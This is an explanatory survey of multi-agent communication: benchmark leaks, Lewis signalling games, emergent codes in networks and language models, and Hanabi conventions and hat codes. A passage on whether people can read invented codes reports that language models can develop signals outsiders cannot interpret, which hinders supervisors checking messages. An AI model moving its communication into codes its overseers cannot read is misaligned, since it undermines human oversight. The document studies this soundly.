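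| Setting | With reasoning | With reasoning and verifier | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | 58.7% | 89.3% | 27.3% | 53.0% |
| Share only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 26.0% | 40.3% |
| Share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% | 33.7% | 52.0% |
| Silent | 38.3% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 94.3% |

Among the pairs that reasoned, the one that could ask and share did best, as a designer would hope. But the silent pair without reasoning beat every talking pair, with or without the verifier. The older Llama 3 8B performed similarly, succeeding 81.3 per cent of the time when silent. On games with seven or eight objects, larger than any in training, silent Llama 3.1 still succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for the pair that reasoned and could talk freely.

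The recovered share depends heavily on the choice of silent baseline. F can be set at 100 per cent because the pooled clues determine the answer. The best talking pair without a verifier then recovered 33 per cent of the gap between S and F if S is the score of the silent pair with reasoning, but −170 per cent if S is the score of the silent pair without reasoning.

The silent pairs could succeed because the game blocked any move that put an object in a wrong bin, so a player could try one bin after another. Even without clues, a pair can place an object in at most five moves: two failed attempts by the first player, a move to the middle, a failed attempt by the second player and then a correct one. The average is three moves if all four bins are equally likely. If neither player wastes a turn, six objects would take 18 moves on average and at most 30, which was the move limit.

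Accepted moves also gave the partner information. Peng and colleagues even told GPT-4o, a larger model they tested without fine-tuning, that any block already in a corner bin must be in the right place.

Silent Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in only 34.7 per cent of games without reasoning, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from particular models, not the environment. But the environment made the effect possible, and its weakness remains even if one model fails to exploit it.

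The silent agents could succeed without reasoning well. Peng and colleagues counted a wrong move as a rule error if the player knew enough to work out the right place. Without the verifier, rule errors made up 29.8 per cent of the silent agents' moves and 38.2 per cent of moves by agents that could ask for and share information. Wrong guesses made without enough information accounted for another 17.5 per cent of moves by the silent agents and 11.6 per cent by the communicating agents.

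With the verifier, rule errors fell to 20.7 per cent of moves for the silent agents and 19.6 per cent for the talking ones. The paper's conclusion that silent agents break the rules more often therefore holds only with the verifier, and even then the difference per move is small. The talking agents also used their messages poorly. Without the verifier, 59.9 per cent of the clues shared by agents that could both ask and share were redundant.

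Peng and colleagues also tested the agents with people. They recruited 32 participants and kept the results of 30, who each played 12 games with four, six or eight objects. Every participant played with all four kinds of agent, each with the verifier, without knowing which kind it was. The teams succeeded in 92.2 per cent of games when the agent could both ask and share, and in 91.1 per cent when it was silent. They took almost the same number of steps, 19.0 and 18.8. When the agent could only share, the success rate was 77.8 per cent.

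The silent agent made 3.64 rejected placements per game and the talking agent 1.92, but the talking agent also sent or requested information 1.9 times per game. Messages replaced failed attempts almost one for one, and each took one turn, so talking saved no time. If each rejected placement had taken three turns, the same games would have averaged about 26 turns with the silent agent and 23 with the talking one. Participants also found the silent agent more confusing, and they tried to communicate with it about three times per game even though it never replied.

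### Where information can leak

The Einstein puzzle let players correct their mistakes with little penalty and gave them few bins to choose from. A designer can look for these and several other ways to succeed without communicating before testing any team.

| Leak | How a silent team can use it | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the environment | The task accepts only correct moves, so each accepted move reveals a fact | Give feedback only at the end |
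| Trial and error | A failed attempt costs no more than a message | Allow one final answer, or make errors expensive |
| Guessable answers | There are few possible answers, or one is right unusually often | Balance the answers and score the best fixed guess |
| Prior knowledge | The agents already know the missing fact from training | Invent the facts, and test the agents without them |
| Visible actions | One agent's behaviour reveals what it has seen | Hide the behaviour, or count it as a channel |
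| Shared surroundings | Both agents observe a signal that tells them what to do | Keep the signal in the silent test |
| Predictable situations | A memorised sequence of actions works every time | Randomise the starting conditions |

In an example from Goldman and Zilberstein, two robots agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. Both can see the weather, so neither needs to send a message on the day. An agent's own observation can also reveal something about its partner's position. If a site has room for only one robot, the robot standing there knows that the other is somewhere else.

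Prior knowledge is a particular concern with language models, which may already know a popular game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses a modified version of the game Craftax and compares three levels of disclosure about the rules to test how much knowledge of the original would help the agents. Performance depended on information about the modified game that the models could not have learned from Craftax.

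The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which teams of units fight battles, is one of the most popular benchmarks for trained agents. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that the battles had so little randomness that they were predictable, and that the information hidden from agents often did not matter. The paper introduced a new version that varies the types of unit and their starting positions. Agents that had done well on the original won less often on the new version.

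Designers can also examine agents after training. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested standard learning methods on 37 cooperative scenarios. In only 16 of them, agents with memory did significantly better than agents that reacted only to their current observation. Memory gave these agents no clear benefit in the other 21, even though researchers often use such tasks to test reasoning under uncertainty.

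Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's private history helps predict its partner's next action, beyond what the partner's own history reveals. They found that it helped in one of five layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game in which both players see everything, and in nine of eleven layouts of a later version designed to hide information. The measure therefore detected a known change in design.

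The measure is only a rough check, however. Agents that choose their actions separately can use only their own histories, so the measure would always be zero if it were calculated exactly from complete histories. Positive values must come from approximations, such as shortened histories. The measure also leaves out anything an agent has learned from a message, because that information is already part of the agent's own history.

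A negative result can also mislead. In Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, the same tests showed no benefit from memory and no link to private information. Tessera and colleagues attribute the memory result to the learning methods' failure to use memory well in that game.

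## What happens when agents must invent their own signals?

Some tasks require agents to communicate but don't give them a language, so they have to settle on what the signals mean as they play. They often succeed, but they can get stuck with signals that mean nothing or develop a code that outsiders can't read.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic problem in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not.

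The sender has four possible rules: A in state 1 and B in state 2, the reverse, always A, or always B. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 pairs of rules. A pair is an equilibrium if neither player can raise the average score by changing only their own rule.

| Sender | Receiver | Pairs | Average score | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different signal in each state | Reads the signals correctly | 2 | 1 | Yes |
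| Different signal in each state | Reads them the wrong way round | 2 | 0 | No |
| Different signal in each state | Ignores them | 4 | ½ | No, the receiver would gain by listening |
| Always the same signal | Would act differently on A and B | 4 | ½ | No, the sender would gain by signalling |
| Always the same signal | Ignores it | 4 | ½ | Yes |

So there are six equilibria. Lewis called the two perfect codes signalling systems. The other four are babbling equilibria, in which the signals carry no information. If the players may also choose at random, there are infinitely many babbling equilibria. For example, the sender can toss a coin to choose a signal while the receiver ignores the signal.

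A little algebra shows why learners can get stuck. Let a be the probability that the sender sends A in state 1 minus the probability that it does so in state 2. Let b be the probability that the receiver chooses act 1 after A minus the probability that it does so after B. The average score is then

½ + ½ab.

If the receiver ignores the signals, b is zero and the sender cannot change the score, and if the signals are uninformative, a is zero and the receiver gains nothing by listening. If both are 0.1, the score is 0.505, so signalling helps, but a learner would need many games to notice. Once a and b have the same sign, each player does better by making its behaviour more consistent, so chance variation can eventually start a code.

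With more states, players can also get stuck with a code that doesn't distinguish all of them. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses signal A for states 1 and 2, B for state 3, and never C. The receiver chooses act 1 after A, and act 3 after B or C, so it chooses the right act two thirds of the time. The sender can't gain by using C for state 2, because the receiver would choose act 3. The receiver can't gain by responding differently to C, because the sender never uses it.

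### Neural networks that start without a language

In 2016, Foerster and colleagues compared two ways for neural networks to learn a code. In the first, agents learned by trial and error from the shared reward. In the second, the training program also calculated how a small change in each message would have changed the receiver's error, and adjusted the sender accordingly. This gave the sender more to learn from than whether the team had won or lost, but it still required a receiver that reacted at least slightly to messages. After training, the agents could send only single bits.

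One test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner can turn on or off. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now been in the room. The team gains 1 point if this is true and loses 1 if it is false. The agents saw only whether they were in the room and, if so, whether the bulb was on. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games. The agents used the bulb to show, after the second day, whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four prisoners, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate.

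In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Trial and error failed, but the second method produced a binary code for the ten digits.

Other researchers turned Lewis's game into the referential game, in which a speaker sees a target and a listener must pick it out from several candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed both agents the same two photographs of objects from 463 categories. Only the speaker knew which was the target, and it could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

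One type of sender used up to 58 different symbols, but another used only two, even when 100 were available. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the two symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. The symbols can't have meant only that, since many pairs of photographs must have shown two living things or two non-living ones. The sender saw both photographs in a pair, so a symbol may have meant something more like "the more animal-like of the two".

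*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a task that required communication in both directions. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The other knew which two of these attributes the team had to report, such as colour and shape. It sent a symbol and received one in reply, twice, and then gave its answer. Every version of the team learned to answer perfectly about the training objects, but accuracy on new combinations of colour, shape and style varied greatly between versions.

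| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Could the answerer remember the first round? | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, so the team had no code for an object it had never seen. With four symbols and two replies, only 16 answers were possible for 64 objects, so the replies had to depend on the questions. Since the answerer couldn't remember the first round, its symbols also had to mean the same thing in both rounds. The code became compositional: its parts stood for parts of the message. For example, the questioner used one symbol to ask for the colour, and the reply "1" then always meant blue.

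The size of this improvement is uncertain because, as *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) points out, the test used only 12 new objects. Kottur and colleagues had already shown that agents can score perfectly in training without developing a code that resembles human language.

### Language models that may not use words

Language models already share a language, so researchers who want them to invent a code have to stop them from using it. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a referential game with eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each round, the sender could use only short strings of meaningless letters, and the receiver chose among four of the objects. The researchers prompted both agents to develop consistent signals, and both learned the right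 answer after each round.

With 25 possible signals and a private notebook for each agent, the pairs were right 86.7 per cent of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With exactly eight signals, the average over eight runs was 54.2 per cent. Some runs succeeded, while others stayed poor throughout. If the sender gave two objects the same signal early on, it had no obvious spare signal to tell them apart, a problem similar to that of the players stuck with a partial code in the three-state game.

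The format of the game also means that such overlaps cause few errors. If two of the eight objects share a signal and the other six have their own, the shared signal is ambiguous only when one of the two is the target and the other is also among the four candidates. A receiver that guesses in those cases is still right about 95 per cent of the time overall. Talebirad and colleagues found that most senders used six or fewer distinct signals for the eight objects. Some also gave old signals new meanings late in the game, which made the receiver's notes useless.

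Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, paired two different models, GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. Each object was a string of four letters, each with eight possible values, and each message was 12 symbols long, using only two kinds of symbol. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each player's prompt after reading only that player's games. The rewritten prompts gave each letter its own block of three symbols, and the receiver picked the right object from eight candidates 90.6 per cent of the time, even for objects that had not come up before.

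Guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent, but that baseline is too low because a receiver can rule out some candidates without knowing what the blocks in a message mean. In a code of this type, an object with a repeated letter produces a message with a repeated block, so the receiver can discard candidates without a repeat. Anand and colleagues calculated that this method alone would score 58.9 per cent. The actual score was still much higher, which leaves the code to explain the difference. It is less clear that two different models agreed on the code, since the same third model wrote both prompts and may have used the same obvious numbering each time.

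A second game had 216 objects and 256 possible messages. The messages were too short to give each letter its own block, so the natural solution was to number the objects and send the number in binary. The best pair scored 11.2 per cent, against 5 per cent for guessing. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 96.8 per cent, so it could use the code but had not discovered it. The receiver had guessed right in only 30 of 471 rounds, and its memory held about one success at a time. It would typically have needed about three to identify the rule.

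The optimiser chose the sender's prompts using a small test, and a code that gave several objects the same message could win that test by luck. Anand and colleagues added a penalty for using one message for two objects, which applies whether or not the receiver understands the message. They also trained the sender first and made the receiver's memory keep its successes. With the penalty, the sender settled on a nearly perfect code in four of seven attempts, and some pairs went on to communicate reliably. The other three attempts fell into the babbling trap again, with b close to zero. In these, the optimiser proposed a workable code at the outset but rejected it because the receiver was still guessing and the new code did not raise the score.

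### Testing whether a message matters

In a referential game, success well above the right baseline is good evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni note in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), that in more complex tasks researchers must first ask whether the agents use their messages at all.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does. Communication needs both, which correspond to nonzero a and b in the formula for Lewis's game.

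Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent could send a message before choosing an action. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. The agents' interests partly conflicted, so these were not common-payoff tasks. The messages helped predict the sender's next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But changing a message left the receiver's behaviour almost the same in 89.3 per cent of games with two actions per player, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

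The link between the sender's messages and its actions appeared even when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the receiver saw it. The link arose because the networks used the same internal layers to choose both the message and the action. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks, it almost disappeared. An observer who only compared messages with the sender's behaviour would therefore have concluded that the agents were communicating, even though the receiver never saw the original messages.

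Researchers can also miss real listening. In the two-bit game with a perfect code, agent 2 says "same" half the time after receiving a 0 and half the time after receiving a 1. Averaged over all games, its answers seem unrelated to the messages. But if we hold agent 2's own bit fixed and change the message, its answer changes every time.

Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend intervening on the message while holding everything else the receiver sees fixed. For a receiver with observation o, the effect of messages m on actions a can be measured as

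Σ p(m) p(a | o, m) log₂ [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)],

summed over all messages and actions. This is zero if the message makes no difference and one bit in the two-bit game.

Muting a trained team is an unreliable test here too, because a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar blank input even if the earlier messages meant nothing. Lowe and colleagues suggest training a second team without a channel and comparing the scores. If the first team scores higher, its messages help. Equal scores don't show that the first team ignores its messages, because the second team may have found another way to coordinate.

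### Can people read the codes?

Agents with a common payoff are rewarded for making the right choice, whatever signals they use, so they can succeed without interpreting a signal in the same way. A sender could use a signal to report rain while the receiver treats it as an instruction to fetch an umbrella, and both would receive the full reward. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies this by placing senders and receivers in separate environments with few observations in common, and measuring both how well they coordinate and how similarly they interpret the signals.

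Designers can push a code towards human language. Lazaridou and colleagues had a sender alternate between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of objects, so that its symbols came to correspond to words. They then showed people 298 pairs of photographs, each with the sender's word for the target. People chose the right photograph 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the photographs showed things the sender had no word for. The sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly.

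A model that knows English may still invent a code that others can't read. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older model, to describe one of ten made-up flags, either in ordinary English or in a concise vocabulary of its own. Fifteen people and several models then tried to identify the flag without seeing that vocabulary.

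| Receiver | English, five words | Invented vocabulary, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93% | 48% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

The invented descriptions were also shorter, so the new words alone don't explain the drop within each row. The differences between rows are more informative. Qwen did nearly as well as GPT-4o with English but much worse with the invented words, which suggests that a copy of the sender can guess associations that other readers don't share. A test that pairs a model with a copy of itself may therefore overstate how clear its messages are.

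The code from Anand and colleagues' first game is easier to inspect because it is written in the players' prompts. The prompts are a good but imperfect guide to the sender's behaviour, since it used its usual block for a letter about 95 per cent of the time. A network trained from scratch has no such description, so people have to reconstruct its code from examples.

How hard it is for an outsider to learn an invented code depends on the code's structure. A person could join Kottur and colleagues' most restricted team after learning three questions and twelve answers. To join the team with 64 symbols, they would have to memorise a separate entry for each of the 64 objects, and those entries wouldn't help with a new object. People who supervise agents face the same difficulty, because they need to know what a message means before they can check whether it is accurate or harmless.

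## How does Hanabi make players inform one another?

In Hanabi, two to five players can see one another's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints from their teammates. The rules fix what each hint literally means, but the team has too few hints to identify every card it needs. Good players therefore also consider why a teammate chose one hint over another. The game tests how players use both grounded information, which is the literal meaning of a hint, and conventions about what else the hint implies.

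### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, or four cards in a game with four or five.

The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player must do one of three things:

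- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player picks a teammate and a colour or rank, and points out all the teammate's cards that match, as in "your first and third cards are red".
- Discard a card, which earns back a token if the team has fewer than eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and a life.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. A 5 that completes a stack also earns back a token. Players may not discuss their hands in any other way, and they may name only a colour or rank that the teammate holds. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. It also ends when the deck runs out and everyone has had one more turn. The rulebook, *Hanabi*, rates a score of 16 to 20 as "excellent" and 25 as "legendary".

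### Why 29 hints are too few

Bard and colleagues worked out that a team can give at most 29 hints if it is to play all 25 cards. It starts with eight tokens and earns four more by completing stacks, since the fifth completed stack ends the game. The rest come from discards, which earn one token each. Half of the 50 cards are surplus, but some can't be discarded in time. When the deck runs out in a two-player game, the players hold ten cards between them, and each can play only one more. At least eight surplus cards therefore stay in their hands, which leaves 17 to discard, and 8 + 17 + 4 = 29.

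Larger teams can have fewer hints because they hold more cards at the end of the game. MIT ESP's *Hanabi II* (2023), a set of class notes, gives 25 hints for three players. The same calculation gives 25 for four players and 22 for five.

A player usually needs two hints to identify a card, one for its colour and one for its rank, so identifying 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. Hints that match several cards reduce this number, and players don't always need both facts. At the start of the game, for example, any 1 is playable. But the team also uses hints to warn players not to discard cards it cannot replace. There is only one 5 of each colour, and if players discard both green 2s, the team can no longer score the four points from green cards above the 1.

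In the talk *Hanabi*, Bouzy (2017) compared two simple programs that play the game. One played or discarded a card only when it knew the card's colour and rank. The other assumed that any card a teammate had pointed out was playable, unless it could prove otherwise. Each program played 10,000 games with copies of itself.

| Players | Acts only on fully identified cards | Assumes that hints mean "play this" |
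|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 19.2 |

One convention raised the score by four or five points. The table probably overstates this gain a little, because the first program is not the best possible literal player. It won't play a 1 of unknown colour even when no cards have been played.

Such a convention also limits what players can tell one another. If a hint about a single card means "play it now", nobody can use that hint merely to report that the card is red. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, points out that the convention is worthwhile when the hints it rules out would rarely have been useful. Goodman added a rule of this kind to a program that chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. With a tenth of a second per move, the program's average score in four-player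 games rose from 17.4 to 19.4, although the gain was only about half a point with a different method of simulation.

### A hint with a second meaning

Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game, with the players here called A, B, C and D in order of play. The red and blue stacks are empty, the white stack has reached 1 and the yellow stack has reached 2. Both green 2s are in the discard pile. B holds a red 1 and a yellow 1, and C holds a blue 1, a red 2 and a yellow 3, among other cards. It is A's turn.

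Player A wants player B to play the red 1, so A points to it and says only that it is red. Pointing out B's 1s would not help much, because B also holds a yellow 1, which is useless, and could not tell the two apart.

From the hint alone, B learns the card's colour but not its rank. But B can see C's blue 1, which C could play at once if A pointed it out. A would be unlikely to pass up that hint to tell B about a red card with no immediate use. The only red card that the team can play now is the 1, so B concludes that this is the red 1 and plays it. Naming the rank would have been more direct, so B may also guess that A avoided it because B holds another 1 that should not be played.

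For this to work, B must assume that A has compared the available hints and chosen a useful one, and A must expect B to assume this. If B takes the hint literally and waits to be told the rank, A has used a token to give B only half the information B needs.

A hint can also inform players other than the one who receives it. Suppose the first player opens the game by telling the third about two red cards. Goodman notes that a human in the second seat might conclude that their own hand has no 1s, because the first player would otherwise have pointed those out.

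### The finesse

In the same position, A can get two cards played with one hint by telling C, "this card is a 2". The card is the red 2, which C cannot yet play because the red stack is empty. Human players call this move a finesse.

| Player | What the player can see | What the player must infer |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's red 1 and C's red 2 | B will notice that the hint looks like a mistake and work out the reason for it |
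| B | C's red 2, but not their own red 1 | A would give this hint only if B held the red 1 and could play it first |
| C | B's red 1, but not their own red 2 | A wants them to play the 2 |

Judging by the stacks alone, C would take the card for the white 2, because the yellow 2 is already on its stack, the green 2s are gone, and the red and blue 2s are not playable yet. B sees that C is about to make a mistake, and the sensible explanation for A inviting it is that B holds the red 1 and can play it before C's turn. B still has to guess which card is the red 1, and players commonly expect it to be the newest. B plays the red 1, and C can then safely play the red 2, even if they still think it is white.

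A never mentioned the red 1, so B has to infer it. If B doesn't, C plays the red 2 too early, and the team loses that card and a life.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) uses formal logic to analyze what a finesse requires. In its simplified version, A follows a fixed strategy: if B has a 1, A tells C about a 2, and if B has no 1, A tells B so, which the real game does not allow. If B knows this strategy, B can infer from a hint to C that B has a 1. If B does not know it, B cannot infer this, because A might have given C the same hint even if B had no 1.

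A must also know that B knows the strategy. Otherwise A can't count on B to draw the right conclusion, so the finesse is risky even if B does know the strategy.

Players can satisfy these conditions without much reasoning during the game. A team could agree in advance that whenever someone points C to an unplayable card, B plays their newest card. B would then just be following a rule, like the driver who has merely learned to stop behind stopped cars. Experienced players write down such rules, as in the H-Group conventions. Bard and colleagues see evidence of theory of mind in beginners, who point out playable cards in their first game and play cards they have only partly identified. They also see evidence in the written conventions, which often justify a rule by what other players believe and intend. These observations are informal, though, and they acknowledge that the role of such reasoning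 is hard to quantify.

### A code from a hat puzzle

Computer programs can get more information from a hint by ignoring most of its literal meaning. The method comes from a puzzle in which five people each wear a red or blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They take turns guessing their own colour aloud. If the first person says "blue" when they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" when they see an even number, the other four can all work out their own colours. The first person is right half the time, so the group averages 4.5 correct guesses out of five.

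Cox and colleagues adapted this to five-player Hanabi in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), replacing the two colours with eight numbers that each stand for a recommended action. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" for the same four positions. A fixed list of priorities determines the recommendation for any hand, starting with a playable 5, then the lowest playable card, then a card that the team no longer needs. Each player can therefore work out the number for every hand except their own.

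The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the four partners, divides by 8, and encodes the remainder in the choice of hint. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth partner on the left means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same partners means 4, 5, 6 or 7. The hint can name any rank or colour in that partner's hand, so the player can always send the required number within the rules.

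In the paper's example, the four numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third partner. Each partner then subtracts the numbers they can see.

| Partner | Numbers this partner can see | Calculation | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 0, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
| Second | 0, 0, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard the first card |
| Third | 0, 4, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
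| Fourth | 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play the third card |

If the numbers had added up to 11, the player would have announced 3. A partner who gets a negative answer adds 8.

One hint token gives each of four people a separate recommendation. The announcement carries only three bits, enough to distinguish eight possibilities, but each partner gets a different three-bit answer from it because each subtracts a different set of visible hands. This is a larger version of the two-bit game, in which the message is useful only when the receiver combines it with private information.

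Recommendations can go out of date. If two partners both hold a playable red 2, the code recommends that both play it, and the team loses a life when the second one is played. The program therefore follows a recommendation to play only if the team has played no cards since the hint, or has played one and made fewer than two errors. It often loses two lives but never the third. Across a million simulated games, it averaged 23.00 points.

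A second version identifies cards instead of recommending actions. Each hint covers the card in each partner's hand that is most likely to be playable. The players divide that card's possible identities into eight groups, and each partner decodes the hint to find the right group. If a card has 16 possible identities and three of them are 1s the team no longer needs, those three share a group, six others get a group each, and the remaining seven share the eighth. A partner may learn the exact card from one hint, and two hints are always enough for a card the team still needs.

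This version averaged 24.68 points and reached 25 in 76 per cent of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards, but otherwise chose actions by the same rules, averaged 24.87 and reached 25 in 91 per cent.

Cox and colleagues believe that people could use the first version with a little practice. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by a programmer of Hanabi bots, calls even a simpler odd-or-even code impractical for people. Neither source reports a trial with people.

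### The rule-based programs of 2019

Bard and colleagues compared the strongest programs with hand-written rules, each playing with copies of itself.

| Program | Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Human-style conventions, with a record of what everyone knows | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | Human-style conventions and a short search | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
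| HatBot | Hat code that recommends actions | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | Hat code that identifies cards | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

With three or more players, all of these outscored the agents that learned by trial and error. WTFWThat, by Jeff Wu, scored the maximum 25 points in 91.5 per cent of five-player games but in only 0.28 per cent of two-player games.

A hat code works better with more players because each hint informs more partners and the hinter has more distinct hints to choose from. The code of Cox and colleagues uses two kinds of hint per partner, so the hinter can choose from eight announcements with five players but only two with two players.

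*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* explains that Wu's program finds at least three options per partner. The hinter can name the colour of the partner's leftmost card, name its rank, or give a hint that does not include that card. The third option always exists because a hand has at least four cards, which cannot all be copies of one card. If everyone already knows that the hand contains another colour and another rank, the third option splits into two. The hinter therefore has 12 to 16 possible announcements in a five-player game, but only three or four in a two-player game.

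A player choosing among twelve possible announcements can convey about 3.6 bits to each of four partners, or 14 bits in all, while a player choosing among three can convey about 1.6 bits to one partner. A two-player team may give 29 hints and a five-player team 22, but the seven extra hints do not come close to making up the difference.

Bouzy's results show more clearly how the number of possible announcements affects the score. Bouzy allowed hints that match no card, such as "you have no green cards", so a player could give each partner any of ten hints. This makes 10 announcements possible with two players, 20 with three and 30 with four. A code needs at least 25 to name any of the 25 kinds of card outright. The card-identifying code averaged 6.7 points with two players, 18.9 with three and 24.6 with four, and a fifth player added only 0.1.

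The two-player version of WTFWThat later improved. According to its documentation, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Simulations of Hanabi strategies*, the program averages 22.52 points with two players and 24.92 with five.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to improve any of these programs. Before each of its moves, one player simulates many deals that fit what it has seen, plays out the rest of each game by the team's usual rules, and picks the action with the best average result. In two-player games, this raised SmartBot's score from 22.99 to 24.21.

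When both players searched in this way independently, they did badly. Each assumed the other was following the usual rules, so it drew false conclusions from moves chosen by search. Lerer and colleagues solved this by having each player repeat its partner's search, using the same random numbers, whenever the calculation was small enough. SmartBot's score then rose to 24.46. As in the finesse, a player can interpret a partner's move correctly only if it knows how the partner chose it.

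### Hanabi with the cards face up

Hanabi can be difficult even when nothing is hidden. *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for one player who knows the order of the whole deck. The player draws the cards one by one and must play, keep or discard each, but can keep only a few at a time. The paper considers how hard it is to determine whether any sequence of choices completes all the stacks.

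If the numbers of colours and ranks can grow without limit, this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all such problems quickly. The result holds even when the player can keep only two cards and the deck has at most two copies of each. If no card has a second copy, the problem becomes easy because the player can never safely discard, so the best plan is to play each card as soon as possible and keep the rest.

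The proof has little bearing on the real deck, which has only 50 cards. Cox and colleagues' cheating players followed simple rules without knowing the order of the deck, yet they lost only 0.13 points on average. Nearly all the difficulty of the ordinary game therefore comes from players not seeing their own cards.

The cheaters' score is a useful full-information baseline, but not an upper limit. Cox and colleagues wondered whether an honest team could beat it, and WTFWThat later did so narrowly, averaging 24.89. No team can average 25, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible. For example, if all fifteen 1s are at the bottom of the deck, the team draws them too late. Lerer and colleagues note that the highest possible average is unknown.

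### Two ways to score a lost game

Under the rulebook, a team is defeated when it loses its third life, and Bard and colleagues score such a game as zero. Much earlier research and a 2018 Hanabi competition instead counted the points the team had earned before losing. A team that plays 20 cards correctly and then makes its third mistake scores 0 under the first rule and 20 under the second.

Averages from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose a team loses its last life in 10 per cent of games, after earning 15 points on average, and averages 22 in the rest. Its overall average is 21.3 if the points from the lost games count and 19.8 if those games score zero. Bard and colleagues expect the difference to be small when agents play with copies of themselves, because such agents rarely misread one another, but it was considerable in their experiments with unfamiliar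 partners.

The scoring rule also changes how a team should play. Suppose a team has 18 points, one life and one turn left, and a card with an even chance of being playable. Playing the card raises the team's expected score to 18.5 if it keeps its points after a mistake, but lowers that score to 9.5 if it loses them. A program tuned for one rule may therefore take the wrong risks under the other, and converting its old scores to the other rule will not show how well it could have played under it.

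## Why do agents that play well with copies of themselves fail with strangers?

In 2018 and 2019, agents that learned Hanabi by trial and error came close to perfect scores in two-player games. They trained in self-play, so each agent's only partner was a copy of itself. When researchers paired agents from separate training runs, most of the new teams scored almost nothing. Each original pair had learned a code that worked, but nothing in training pushed different pairs to learn the same one.

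### Why trial and error is a poor way to learn a code

An agent that learns by trial and error mostly takes the action it rates highest and occasionally tries another. If the score improves, it takes the new action more often. This works badly for learning signals, because the meaning of a signal depends on all the situations where the sender uses it.

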